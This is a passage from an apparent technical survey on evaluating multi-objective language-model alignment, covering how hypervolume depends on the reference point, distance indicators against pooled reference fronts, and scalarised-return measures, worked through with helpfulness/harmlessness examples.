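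*Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives an example in which changing the reference point reverses which of two sets has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point at $(11,9)$, one set has a hypervolume of 44 and the other 40. Moving the point to $(10,11)$, which is closer on one objective and farther away on the other, changes these values to 48 and 49.

### Rules for placing the reference point

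Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score on each objective across all the methods and subtracting 10% of the range. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) uses the same rule and gives two reasons for it. First, the reference point is worse than every point on every front, so every undominated point is included in the calculation. Second, the margin depends on the range, so the reference point is not too far away.

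With A and B alone, both objectives run from 1 to 9. The rule puts the reference point at $1-0.8=0.2$ on each axis, and B wins by 48.04 to 43.44. Adding a useless third model that scores $(-2,-2)$ extends both ranges to −2 to 9 and moves the reference point to $(-3.1,-3.1)$. A then wins by 112.41 to 107.11. A weak baseline, or one failed training run if the rule pools all seeds, can therefore change which of two good methods ranks first.

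Using only the pooled front to set the range solves this problem, because the third model is dominated and the reference point stays at $(0.2,0.2)$. It doesn't help if the new model is extreme but undominated. For example, a model that refuses everything might score $(-10,10)$. The reference point would then move to $(-11.9,0.1)$, and A would win by 152.01 to 144.31.

There is no standard margin between the nadir and the reference point. *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation*, by Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, lists studies that used the same test problem but placed the reference point at the nadir or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it. The paper proposes choosing the reference point so that evenly spread solutions on a straight front contribute about equally to the hypervolume.

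Suppose $n$ evenly spaced points span a range $l$ on each of two objectives, so that neighbours differ by $l/(n-1)$ on each. Removing an inner point reduces the hypervolume by the area of a square with sides of $l/(n-1)$. Removing an end point reduces it by the area of a rectangle with one side of $l/(n-1)$ and the other equal to the margin between the nadir and the reference point. The two areas are equal if the margin is also $l/(n-1)$.

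Li and colleagues give the general formula, a margin of $l/h$, where $h$ is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$\binom{h+m-1}{m-1}\le n$$

The left-hand side is also the number of preference vectors in a grid with a spacing of $1/h$, so for a full grid, the recommended margin as a share of the range equals the grid's spacing. For eleven preference vectors and two objectives, the margin is the usual 10%, but for Zhong and colleagues' 715 vectors and ten objectives, it is 25%. For the 13 vectors that Lee and colleagues used with three objectives, it would be a third of the range.

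In the running example, the pooled front has its nadir at $(1,1)$ and a range of 8. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Reference point | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadir | (1, 1) | 30 | 37 |
| 10% beyond the nadir | (0.2, 0.2) | 43.44 | 48.04 |
| Ishibuchi and colleagues, $n=5$ | (−1, −1) | 66 | 67 |
| Ishibuchi and colleagues, $n=3$ | (−3, −3) | 110 | 105 |
| 100% beyond the nadir | (−7, −7) | 222 | 205 |

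Both models have five settings, but B has only three distinct points, so even the more principled rule gives two answers, depending on whether $n$ counts settings or distinct points. Its derivation also assumes a straight, evenly filled front, which neither model has. Li and colleagues suggest the last rule for users who prefer extreme solutions, but report no consensus when nobody has stated a preference.

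Researchers can also fix the reference point without looking at the methods under comparison. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets it from randomly sampled solutions, because a large gap between algorithms can leave the weaker ones entirely outside the region that counts toward the hypervolume. For language models, a researcher could set the point from the scores of the starting model or an older baseline before seeing any results.

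The reference point can also set a minimum standard. If a harmlessness score of 4 or below is unacceptable, the hypervolume can be measured from $(0,4)$, so that A's settings at $(7,4)$ and $(9,1)$ add nothing. A's hypervolume is then 17 and B's is 23. This choice of reference point is easier to defend than a percentage because it is based on what is acceptable for users.

### One set of results, two reference points

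*APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on four rewards, shows how much the size of a lead can depend on this choice. The rewards measure legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetics. The paper uses hypervolume in three settings:

- The main results compare final models, with the untuned base model as the reference point.
- The training curves compare ten checkpoints of each model on held-out prompts, with scores from early in training as the reference point.
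- The ablation study, which removes parts of the method one at a time, uses the same early-training point but takes its scores from training batches.

APEX reports 10.9 times the hypervolume of training with equal fixed weights in the main results, and 3.2 times in the training curves. The two figures use different reference points, and the first is for a single final model while the second is for a front of checkpoints. Changing only the reference point lowers the final models' ratio from 10.9 to 2.3 when hypervolume is measured from the early-training point, which is worse than the base model on all four rewards.

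For a single model, hypervolume is the product of its gains over the reference point. APEX gains less than the fixed-weight model on legible text, 0.24 compared with 0.29. It gains 1.5 times as much on human preference, 2.1 times as much on image quality and 4.4 times as much on aesthetics, and the four ratios multiply to about 11. The aesthetics ratio is large because the fixed-weight model barely improved on the base model's score, from 5.39 to 5.51.

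Using the base model as the reference point also means that a model scoring below it on any objective has zero hypervolume. A specialist trained only on legible text scores zero because its image quality falls from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetics from 5.39 to 5.32. With the early-training point as the reference, it would have about half the fixed-weight model's hypervolume. The base model is a sensible reference for checking whether training improved every objective, but a change of 0.01 in a single training run is weak evidence of a real decline.

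### Changing the units

Multiplying all helpfulness scores by 10, and the reference point's helpfulness coordinate with them, stretches every box by the same factor. More generally, if each score becomes $a_iv_i+b_i$ with $a_i>0$, and the reference point changes in the same way, then

$$\mathrm{HV}_{\text{new}}=\left(\prod_i a_i\right)\mathrm{HV}_{\text{old}}$$

Rescaling a reward model's scores leaves hypervolume rankings and ratios unchanged if the reference point is rescaled with them, so the two reward models don't need matching units. The 10% rule meets this condition automatically because its reference point moves with the scores.

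If the reference point stays fixed at $(0,0)$, adding 5 to every score has the same effect as moving the reference point to $(-5,-5)$, and A then wins by 162 to 151. A reference point of $(0,0)$ has no special meaning for rewards, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. It is more reasonable for scores with a natural minimum. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses zero for tasks scored by accuracy, although zero may still be so far below the actual scores that the extreme points decide the ranking.

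Nonlinear transformations can change the result even if they preserve the order of the scores. Replacing each harmlessness score with its square root preserves every dominance relation, but with $(0,0)$ as the reference point, A then has a hypervolume of 19.6 and B has 18.8. A logistic function, which maps rewards to the range from 0 to 1, can have a similar effect.

For the same reasons, raw hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable. Multiplying both rewards by five makes every hypervolume 25 times larger. *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation* (2025) divides hypervolume by the size of the box between the reference point and an ideal point that all methods share. With an ideal point of $(10,10)$, A would have a normalized hypervolume of 0.47 and B 0.51. This makes the numbers easier to read, but the ranking still depends on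 the reference point.

### Three or more objectives

With three objectives, the hypervolume is a sum of slabs instead of slices. Sorting the points by their third score gives the boundaries of the slabs, and each slab's volume is its thickness times the two-objective area covered by the points that reach it. For example, the points $(3,2,1)$ and $(2,1,3)$, measured from zero, both reach the slab from 0 to 1, where together they cover an area of 6. Only the second reaches the slab from 1 to 3, where it covers an area of 2. The total volume is $6\times1+2\times2=10$.

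Moving the reference point out by $t$ on all three axes gives

$$V+t\,(A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23})+t^2(M_1+M_2+M_3)+t^3$$

Here $V$ is the original volume, $M_i$ is the best score on objective $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the area the front covers on objectives $i$ and $j$, ignoring the third. A moderately distant reference point therefore rewards models that do well on two objectives and badly on the third.

Ishibuchi and colleagues found that how much the reference point matters depends on the shape of the front. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the set of 50 points with the largest hypervolume, with reference points at the nadir and at 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10 times its distance from the ideal. On one triangular front, the best set was the same for all four reference points beyond the nadir. On an inverted triangular front, all 50 points were in the interior when the reference point was at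 the nadir, and all but one were on the sides when it was farthest away.

The inverted triangle is probably the more relevant shape for language models, because each of its corners is best on one objective and worst on the other two, much like a specialist trained on a single reward. If so, comparisons on three rewards may be especially sensitive to the reference point. The number of objectives also matters: with five, the 1.1 setting was too close for the best set to cover even the ordinary triangular front.

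Computing the hypervolume is rarely a problem for two or three objectives, where the time grows as $n\log n$ for $n$ points. For seven or more objectives, the best general bound that Friedrich and colleagues cite grows as $n^{(m+2)/3}$, where $m$ is the number of objectives. For Zhong and colleagues' 715 points and ten objectives, that is about $2.6\times10^{11}$ steps, ignoring constant factors.

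Monte Carlo sampling instead estimates the hypervolume by drawing random points in the box between the reference point and an ideal point, then calculating the share that the front dominates. With 10,000 samples and a true share of one half, the standard error of that share is 0.005. Using the same random points for methods with similar scores partly cancels the sampling error when they are compared. Estimates of a single solution's contribution to the hypervolume can be less reliable. In tests with five objectives, *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* found that their accuracy fell sharply as the reference point moved away from the nadir.

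### Points that no linear user would choose

Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume has no clear meaning for users. Users do not experience an extra 4 units of area as a benefit. Adding an extreme point that nobody wants can raise hypervolume a lot, while adding a valuable point close to existing ones may raise it very little.

They also argue that hypervolume is the wrong measure if users are known to value the objectives by a weighted sum. In the earlier front of $(1,9)$, $(4,5)$ and $(9,1)$, no preference vector selects the middle point, yet it raises the hypervolume measured from $(0,0)$ from 17 to 29. A method could get most of its hypervolume from such points without helping any of these users.

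But users may not think in weighted sums. Someone who needs at least 4 on both objectives would choose $(4,5)$, because each of the other two points falls short on one of them. Hypervolume gives credit for including that point. Weighted sums are convenient for training a model and stating a preference, but we would need evidence from users to show that they judge answers that way.

A developer who accepts linear preferences can measure the area under the straight lines between supported points. The point $(4,5)$ adds nothing to this area. The measure also suits an operator who mixes models at random. In the running example, with the reference point at $(0,0)$, it reverses the ranking. A's area rises from 47 to 55 and B's from 51 to 53, because A's points are more widely spread and the lines between them add more area.

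Li and Yao describe the integrated preference functional, a measure that makes the assumption about users explicit. The original version values solutions by weighted sums, so only supported points affect the result. A later version uses the Tchebycheff method and counts every undominated point, but it needs an ideal point, which can also affect the result.

### When hypervolume is the training target

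Some evolutionary algorithms use hypervolume to guide the search as well as to judge its result. They treat the whole set of solutions as one object and try to increase its hypervolume. The value of a point then depends on its neighbours. On a two-objective front sorted by helpfulness, removing an inner point $i$ would lose

$$(x_i-x_{i-1})(y_i-y_{i+1})$$

where $x$ is helpfulness and $y$ is harmlessness. Raising the point's helpfulness slightly adds area at a rate of $y_i-y_{i+1}$, and raising its harmlessness adds area at a rate of $x_i-x_{i-1}$. These rates act like weights that the rest of the front sets, so the developer does not have to specify a preference vector for each point. The method can also settle in a dent that weighted sums would miss. A dominated point adds no area, however, so a small change to it earns nothing until it reaches the front.

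The reference point becomes part of the training objective because it takes the place of the missing neighbour at each end of the front. For A's point at $(9,1)$, extra harmlessness adds area at a rate of 2 wherever the reference point is. Extra helpfulness adds area at a rate of 1 if the reference point is at $(0,0)$, and 4.1 if it is at $(-3.1,-3.1)$. A distant reference point therefore pushes the end points further out and increases the risk of over-optimisation there.

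Friedrich and colleagues studied where a fixed number of points lie when chosen to maximise hypervolume. They also calculated an approximation ratio, the factor by which a set's scores would need to grow to match every point on the true front. Among sets that include both ends of the front, the one with the largest hypervolume also had the best possible ratio on straight fronts and on curves of the form $y=c/x$. If the sets don't have to include both ends, the reference point partly determines which parts of the front the points cover.

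A method trained to maximise hypervolume has an advantage in any comparison that uses hypervolume with the same reference point, much as a model has an advantage when the reward model it was trained on is also the judge. Measuring from other reference points would show whether the method's lead depends on the one used in training. The method would still benefit from having been trained to maximise hypervolume, so the comparison also needs a measure that it did not optimise.

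## Measuring extent, gaps and distance from a reference front

Hypervolume combines a front's quality and extent in a single number, so researchers often report other indicators alongside it. Some use only the front itself and measure how far it extends or how evenly its points are spaced. Others measure how far the front falls short of a reference front, the best set of results available for comparison.

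### Extent

Maximum spread is the diagonal of the box that just contains the front:

$$\mathrm{MS}(S)=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\max_{\mathbf v\in S}v_i-\min_{\mathbf v\in S}v_i\right)^2}$$

In the running example, model A's scores run from 1 to 9 on both objectives, so its spread is $\sqrt{8^2+8^2}=11.3$. Model B's helpfulness runs from 4 to 7 and its harmlessness from 5 to 8, so its spread is 4.2.

Tan and colleagues divide the sum by the number of objectives before taking the root. Their version, a kind of average range per objective, gives 8 for A and 3 for B. They use it to evaluate their training method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which allows a temporary loss on one objective if the others gain enough. On BeaverTails, PLC had a spread of 1.4 and RiC had 0.6. Their grid ran only from 0.1 to 0.9 on each objective, so these figures leave out the two extreme preferences.

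Maximum spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores on each objective, so two models at $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$ have the same spread as all five of A's settings. A front that spans 11.2 on one objective and only 1.6 on the other also has the same spread. Reporting the range of each objective separately reveals this imbalance.

Bad results can also increase the spread. If B had one failed setting at $(0,0)$, its spread would rise from 4.2 to 10.6. Researchers should therefore remove dominated points before calculating the spread.

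### Gaps

Sparsity is the usual measure of gaps in multi-objective reinforcement learning. For each objective, sort the front's $n$ scores into $s_{i,1}\le\dots\le s_{i,n}$ and square the steps between neighbours:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity}(S)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(s_{i,k+1}-s_{i,k}\right)^2$$

Lower sparsity is better. A's helpfulness scores are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the squared steps add up to 16. Its harmlessness scores are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and their squared steps add up to 18. A's sparsity is therefore $(16+18)/4=8.5$. B's three distinct points give $10/2=5$, so B looks better on this measure even though its front is narrower.

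To see why, suppose $n$ points divide a range $L$ into equal steps on each of two objectives. The sparsity is then

$$\frac{2L^2}{(n-1)^2}$$

Evenly spaced points with A's range and number of points would have a sparsity of 8, close to A's actual 8.5. For B, the figure would be 4.5, compared with an actual 5. The difference between the models therefore comes almost entirely from the width of their fronts and the number of points, rather than from uneven steps. A model that gives nearly the same answer at every setting has a sparsity close to zero, the best possible value.

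Sparsity also depends heavily on the preference grid. By the formula, going from 11 evenly spaced points to 101 makes sparsity 100 times smaller. In Zhong and colleagues' tests with supervised fine-tuning, the sparsity of Rewarded Soups fell from 0.68 with three objectives to 0.03 with ten, but the number of preference vectors also rose from 21 to 715, which probably explains much of the fall.

Spacing measures whether the gaps are equal, whatever their size. For each point, find the distance $d_k$ to its nearest neighbour, usually by adding up the differences on all objectives. Spacing is the standard deviation of these distances:

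$$\mathrm{Spacing}(S)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(d_k-\bar d\right)^2}$$

A's nearest-neighbour distances are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which give a spacing of 0.84. B's are all 3, so its spacing is 0, the best possible value.

Spacing can miss a large hole because it uses only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. For the points $(1,9)$, $(2,8)$, $(8,2)$ and $(9,1)$, that distance is always 2, so the spacing is 0 despite the hole in the middle. Sparsity does reflect the hole, with a value of 25.3. With three or more objectives, however, sparsity can understate the distance between points because it sorts the values of each objective separately. The points $(1,2,3)$, $(2,3,1)$ and $(3,1,2)$ have steps of 1 on every objective, although each point is about 2.4 away from the other two.

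Neither indicator measures quality. Here are the results for both models and for their pooled front, $(1,9), (4,8), (6,7), (7,5), (9,1)$:

| Indicator | Model A | Model B | Pooled front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum spread (higher is better) | 11.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 8.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Spacing (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0 | 1.30 |

The pooled front is at least as good as either model everywhere, yet it has the worst sparsity and the worst spacing.

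Duplicate points also change the results. Counting all five of B's settings, including the two duplicates, lowers its sparsity from 5 to 2.5 but raises its spacing from 0 to 1.34. Researchers should remove duplicates and state how many distinct points remain.

Sparsity and spacing can also disagree in published results. In the two-objective experiment described earlier, which used Llama 2, Rewarded Soups scored better on both than Panacea, Zhong and colleagues' steerable model. With Llama 1, Panacea scored better on both. On a task that added conciseness as a third objective, Panacea had better sparsity (48 against 212), and the two methods were almost equal on spacing (65.8 against 65.2). With direct preference optimization on the same task, Panacea still had better sparsity but worse spacing.

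The units also make these numbers hard to interpret. For the models trained with direct preference optimization, Zhong and colleagues score accuracy between 0 and 1. On that scale, the spacing defined above cannot exceed 1.5, but they report values of about 2 to 4. Their figures must therefore include a scaling factor or follow a different formula.

Crowding distance measures the gap around a single point, which shows where a front is thin. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it to decide where to train next. For each objective, they take the difference between the scores of the point's two neighbours, divide it by the front's range, and add up the results. A's three middle settings have crowding distances of 0.875 at $(3,8)$, 1 at $(5,6)$ and 1.125 at $(7,4)$, so the front is thinnest around $(7,4)$. Their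 algorithm starts from the policies in the emptiest areas and improves one objective at a time while keeping the others above a threshold. They tested it on control problems with up to nine objectives, not on language models.

### Distance from a reference front

Distance indicators measure how far a method's front is from a reference front $R$. The true front is unknown, so researchers usually build $R$ by pooling the results of every method they test and keeping the undominated points. In the running example, $R$ is the pooled front in the table above.

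Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each reference point to the method's nearest point:

$$\mathrm{IGD}(S,R)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{\mathbf r\in R}\min_{\mathbf v\in S}\lVert\mathbf r-\mathbf v\rVert$$

A matches the two ends of the reference front exactly and misses the three middle points by 1, 1.41 and 1, so its IGD is 0.68. B matches the middle points but misses $(1,9)$ by 3.16 and $(9,1)$ by 4.47, so its IGD is 1.53. The measure is called "inverted" because it takes distances from the reference front to the method's points. Measuring in the other direction would give B a perfect score of zero, because all of its points are on the reference front, even though it lacks both ends.

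IGD penalizes any difference from a reference point, even an improvement. B's nearest point to $(1,9)$ is $(4,8)$, which is 1 worse on harmlessness and 3 better on helpfulness, and both differences add to the distance. A model at $(1,8)$ would be closer to $(1,9)$, although $(4,8)$ dominates $(1,8)$.

A modified version, IGD+, counts only shortfalls by replacing each difference $r_i-v_i$ with zero if the method's score is higher. B then misses $(1,9)$ by only 1 and $(9,1)$ by 2, which lowers its result to 0.60. A's stays at 0.68, so the ranking reverses.

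The additive epsilon indicator reports the worst shortfall instead of the average. It is the smallest amount that, when added to all of a method's scores, lets the method match or beat every reference point:

$$\varepsilon(S,R)=\max_{\mathbf r\in R}\ \min_{\mathbf v\in S}\ \max_i\,(r_i-v_i)$$

A needs 1 more on each objective, and B needs 2 more because its best helpfulness score is 7 while the reference front reaches 9. Lower values are again better.

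Epsilon has a direct meaning for users who value the objectives by a weighted sum. For every reference point $\mathbf r$, the method has some point $\mathbf v$ that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf r-\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf v=\sum_i w_i(r_i-v_i)\le\varepsilon$$

Someone choosing from A's measured settings therefore loses at most 1 compared with choosing from the reference front, whatever their weights. With B, the loss can reach 2. The drawback is that epsilon depends only on the largest shortfall, so a method that falls short by 1 in one place gets the same epsilon as one that falls short by 1 everywhere.

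Set coverage is the share of one method's points that the other method's points dominate or equal, and it needs no reference front. B does better on this measure because it covers three fifths of A's points, while A covers none of B's.

The share ignores the size of each win. B's $(7,5)$ would still cover A's $(7,4)$ if the lead were 0.01 instead of 1. A could also improve its result by deleting its three middle settings, because B covers neither of the two that would remain. The share is easiest to interpret when both methods use the same preference grid and researchers count every distinct setting, including those dominated by another setting of the same method.

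### Problems with a pooled reference front

Adding another method can change a pooled front. Suppose a third model, C, has two settings, at $(3,9)$ and $(9,4)$. These dominate A's two end points and replace them in the reference front, which becomes $(3,9), (4,8), (6,7), (7,5), (9,4)$.

| Indicator | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | 0.68 | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
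| IGD+ | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Epsilon | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B have not changed, but B now has the better IGD and the two tie on epsilon. IGD values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same reference front.

A pooled front also favors whichever method supplied most of it, because a method's distance to each point it contributed is zero. If B contributed ten more points between its existing ones, the distances for its two misses would be averaged over 15 reference points instead of five. Its IGD would fall from 1.53 to 0.51, although its front would reach no further. B's epsilon would stay at 2, since it does not depend on how many reference points B matches.

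Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) provide a likely example in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*. Their method, Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), trains a shared starting model for each group of users with compatible needs, then uses 20 examples to adapt it to a user. They compare APO with six alternatives, including Rewarded Soups, RiC and the untuned base model, and pool the results of all seven methods into reference fronts.

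APO had the lowest or joint-lowest IGD in 21 of 24 comparisons. In two of them its IGD was 0.00, so it must have supplied all or nearly all of the reference front, and the other methods' IGDs measure little more than their distance from APO. Yang and colleagues also build a separate reference front for each user group and preference vector. Their IGD therefore measures how close a method comes to the best results for a given preference, not whether one front covers the whole range of preferences.

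Tan and colleagues also build their reference front by pooling points from all the algorithms they test. They report that PLC's front encloses those of all the baselines. If it fully encloses them, the reference front contains only PLC's points, and PLC's IGD must be zero. A low IGD for PLC then adds no evidence beyond the observation that its front lies outside the others.

Finally, a pooled front leaves out whatever every method missed. If B were the only model tested, its IGD and epsilon would both be zero, even though its helpfulness ranges only from 4 to 7. Several cautious models compared only with each other could all score well for the same reason.

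One remedy is to include models trained to extend the reference front. According to Takeshita and colleagues, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) do this for reinforcement learning across different environments. When the true front is unavailable, they pool the results of specialists trained separately for each environment. Takeshita and colleagues considered this impractical for circuit design, where every problem would need its own language model, so they pooled all their models and trials instead. With two or three rewards, a developer can usually train one specialist per reward, and perhaps a few models at intermediate weights.

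A pooled reference front is also hard for a single trial to match, because it combines the best results from many attempts. Takeshita and colleagues divide each trial's hypervolume by that of the pooled front, and their best method averaged 43% after ten rounds of generating circuits. Its share of what is possible could be lower, because the true front may lie beyond the pooled one.

A second set of prompts also helps here. If researchers build the reference front on one set and measure the methods on the other, a method gets no credit for matching its own scores that were high by chance. If they publish the front's coordinates, others can reuse it in later papers with the same scorers and prompts.

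### Putting the objectives on a common scale

Multiplying one reward by a constant changes distances. It doesn't change set coverage, and it doesn't change hypervolume ratios if the reference point is rescaled too. Tripling every helpfulness score in the example raises A's IGD+ from 0.68 to 1.2 and B's from 0.60 to 1.4, so A replaces B as the better model on that measure. Halving the original scores instead makes the two models tie on epsilon. Reward model scores have arbitrary units, so researchers need to put the objectives on a common scale before measuring distances.

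The most common choice is min–max normalisation:

$$v_i'=\frac{v_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

The result depends on which points set the minimum and maximum. Takeshita and colleagues use every solution from every model, while Teoh and colleagues use only the optimal front. In the running example, both objectives range from 1 to 9, so A's epsilon becomes 0.125 and B's 0.25. If every point counts, adding a failed run that scores $(-7,1)$ doubles the helpfulness range to 16, and B's epsilon falls to 0.125, the same as A's. As with the reference point for hypervolume, using only the pooled front prevents a new model from changing the range unless that model is extreme but undominated.

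Min–max normalisation also enlarges small differences. If all methods score between 5.0 and 5.2 on an objective, a difference of 0.1 becomes half the range, even if it is no larger than the noise. When all solutions have the same score, the formula divides by zero, so Takeshita and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator.

Normalising each method by its own range works for crowding distance, which compares points within one front. It would be a mistake for spread or distance from a reference front, because A and B would both appear to run from 0 to 1.

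Researchers can also set the scale before seeing any results, by standardizing scores on each objective with the mean and standard deviation of the starting model's scores. A distance of 1 then means one standard deviation of the starting model's scores, and adding new methods does not change the scale. For circuits, Takeshita and colleagues instead use ratios to a known correct design during training, so a score of 1 means equal performance. Such ratios do not suit reward-model scores, which, unlike power and area, have no meaningful zero.

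### Which indicators to report together

The most useful measures of extent are the highest and lowest scores on each objective after removing dominated points. They take no more space to report than maximum spread, and they show which end of the front is missing.

A measure of gaps should not favor a narrow front. One simple option is to report the largest step on each objective across the full pooled range, including the distance from the method's end points to the ends of that range. B's largest step in helpfulness is then 3, from the pooled minimum of 1 to its own minimum of 4, while A's is 2. In harmlessness, B's largest step is 4 and A's is 3. A report can also include sparsity and spacing, for comparison with earlier work, and the number of distinct points.

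Epsilon and IGD+ are complementary measures of distance from the reference front, because epsilon gives the worst shortfall and IGD+ gives the average. Reporting either one requires stating the coordinates of the reference front, the methods that supplied each point and the normalisation. Hypervolume is worth reporting with them because it needs no reference front. Set coverage, computed in both directions, shows whether one method's results dominate another's.

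## Measuring whether each stated preference is served

The measures so far do not depend on which preference vector produced each point, so a method can have an excellent front and still give its users the wrong results. For example, the faulty copy of model A described earlier, with its settings reversed, matches A in hypervolume, spread and distance from any reference front.

To catch this fault, a researcher has to judge each result by the weights that produced it. If $\mathbf J(\pi_{\mathbf w})$ is the reward vector a model reaches when the user asks for $\mathbf w$, its weighted sum is the scalarised return:

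$$s_{\mathbf w}=\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf J(\pi_{\mathbf w})$$

### Four summaries of the returns

A model has one return for each preference vector on the grid $W$. Four measures reduce these returns to a single number:

| Measure | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inner product | $\frac{1}{\lvert W\rvert}\sum_{\mathbf w\in W}s_{\mathbf w}$ | Higher |
| Expected utility | $\mathbb E_{\mathbf w\sim p}\left[s_{\mathbf w}\right]$ | Higher |
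| Minimum scalarised return | $\min_{\mathbf w\in W}s_{\mathbf w}$ | Higher |
| Preference gap | $\max_{\mathbf w\in W}s_{\mathbf w}-\min_{\mathbf w\in W}s_{\mathbf w}$ | Lower |

Here $p$ is an assumed distribution of users' preferences. The mean inner product is the expected utility when every preference vector on the grid is equally common.

The next table gives the returns for the running example, along with the returns each model could have had using the best of its five points for each weight.

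| Weight on helpfulness | A's return | Best of A's points | B's return | Best of B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A has the higher mean inner product, 7.3 compared with 7.0. B has the higher minimum, 6.5 compared with 5.5, and the smaller gap, 1.5 compared with 3.5. The faulty copy of A has a mean inner product of only 3.3, so this measure does detect the reversed settings.

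A loses 0.2 utility on average because it returns the wrong point for some requests. At a weight of 0.75 it returns $(7,4)$, which gives that user a utility of 6.25, although its own $(9,1)$ would give 7. B always returns the best point it has. A paper that reports expected utility should therefore state whether the model or the researcher picked the point for each preference.

Hypervolume and mean inner product can also rank real models differently. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of steering a model between helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM, which guides a frozen language model with one small reward model per objective, had a larger hypervolume than multi-objective decoding (97.7 against 88.7) but a lower mean inner product (1.78 against 2.36).

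The preference gap is the easiest of the four to misread. Lee and colleagues warn that it can be small because a model ignores the preference. A model that returned $(6,7)$ whatever the user asked for would have a gap of 1 and a minimum of 6, better than A on both measures. The gap also penalizes a model for doing well at the extremes. If A's most helpful setting scored $(12,1)$ instead of $(9,1)$, its gap would rise from 3.5 to 6.5, even though no user would be worse off.

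### Why the worst case depends on an arbitrary zero

Now add 10 to every harmlessness score. No response changes, and neither does the order of any two responses.

| Measure | A | B | A, after adding 10 | B, after adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inner product | 7.3 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.75 | 7 |
| Preference gap | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10.25 | 11 |

A now has the higher minimum and the smaller gap, which reverses both comparisons. Any constant above 3 reverses the comparison of minimums, and any constant above 7 also reverses the comparison of gaps.

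Training on comparisons cannot rule out such a constant, because it leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary. Other scorers can have a meaningful zero. For example, a classifier's log-odds are zero when both classes are equally likely. But that zero need not be equivalent to zero on another objective's scale.

Adding a constant $c$ to the harmlessness score raises the weighted return by $(1-w)c$, where $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. With $c=10$, a user who wants only harmlessness appears to gain 10, and a user who wants only helpfulness gains nothing. The minimum therefore shifts towards users who care about helpfulness, where B is weak. But both models gain the same amount at any given weight, so the difference between their returns at each weight stays the same, as does the difference between their averages.

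Mean inner product still depends on the units. It sums one term per objective, the average of $w_iJ_i$, so multiplying a reward by a constant multiplies its term by the same constant. When each method is higher on one term, changing the units can change which method has the higher total. In the example, A is higher on both terms (3.5 to 3.25 for helpfulness and 3.8 to 3.75 for harmlessness), so no change of units can put B ahead.

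Normalisation removes the unknown constant but does not establish a correct zero. Subtracting the starting model's average score on each objective can cancel any constant in the reward model. The minimum then measures the smallest gain over the starting model. If the starting model scores $(3,3)$, B has the better minimum, with 3.5 against A's 2.5. If it scores $(6,2)$, A has the better minimum, with 1.25 against B's 1. Gain over the starting model has a clear meaning, but it is not the same as user satisfaction. Min–max normalisation also cancels the constant, but the result depends on which points set the range.

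Ranks don't depend on a reward's zero or units, but they ignore how large the differences are. Lee and colleagues use smoothed ranks during training to estimate which preferences MAESTRO currently serves worst, replacing each reward with a measure of how the response compares with others in the same batch. Min–max normalisation gave similar fronts but required knowing each reward's range in advance. The minimum and gap they publish use the reward models' own scores, so adding a constant to one model's scores could change them.

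A safer measure of the worst case is the largest shortfall from the best return available at the same weight:

$$\max_{\mathbf w\in W}\left(\max_{\mathbf v\in R}\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf v-s_{\mathbf w}\right)$$

where $R$ is the reference front. An added constant cancels because it raises both terms equally. With the pooled front as $R$, A's largest shortfall is 1, at equal weights, and B's is 2, at a weight of 1 on helpfulness. The result still depends on the units and on the methods that supplied the reference front, and noise makes the best measured return look too high.

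Lee and colleagues use a similar quantity, $\varepsilon$, in their theory. If a steerable model comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return at every preference, its worst-case return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best any such model could achieve. They suggest measuring the largest gap in return between the steerable model and separately trained ones, which gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ because the separately trained models may fall short of the best possible return.

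### Which users the average represents

A has the higher mean inner product only because of the two extreme preferences, where it beats B by 1 and 2. It loses by 0.25, 1 and 0.25 at the three weights in between. The five-point grid places 40% of users at the extremes. If the two extreme preferences are equally common, and so are the three between them, A has the higher expected utility only when more than a quarter of users are at the extremes.

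A finer distribution of users' weights can reverse the ranking. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each user gets the result from the nearest of the five settings, each end setting serves half as many users as each of the others. Some users at the end settings also give a little weight to the other objective. Expected utility is then 6.75 for A and 6.83 for B.

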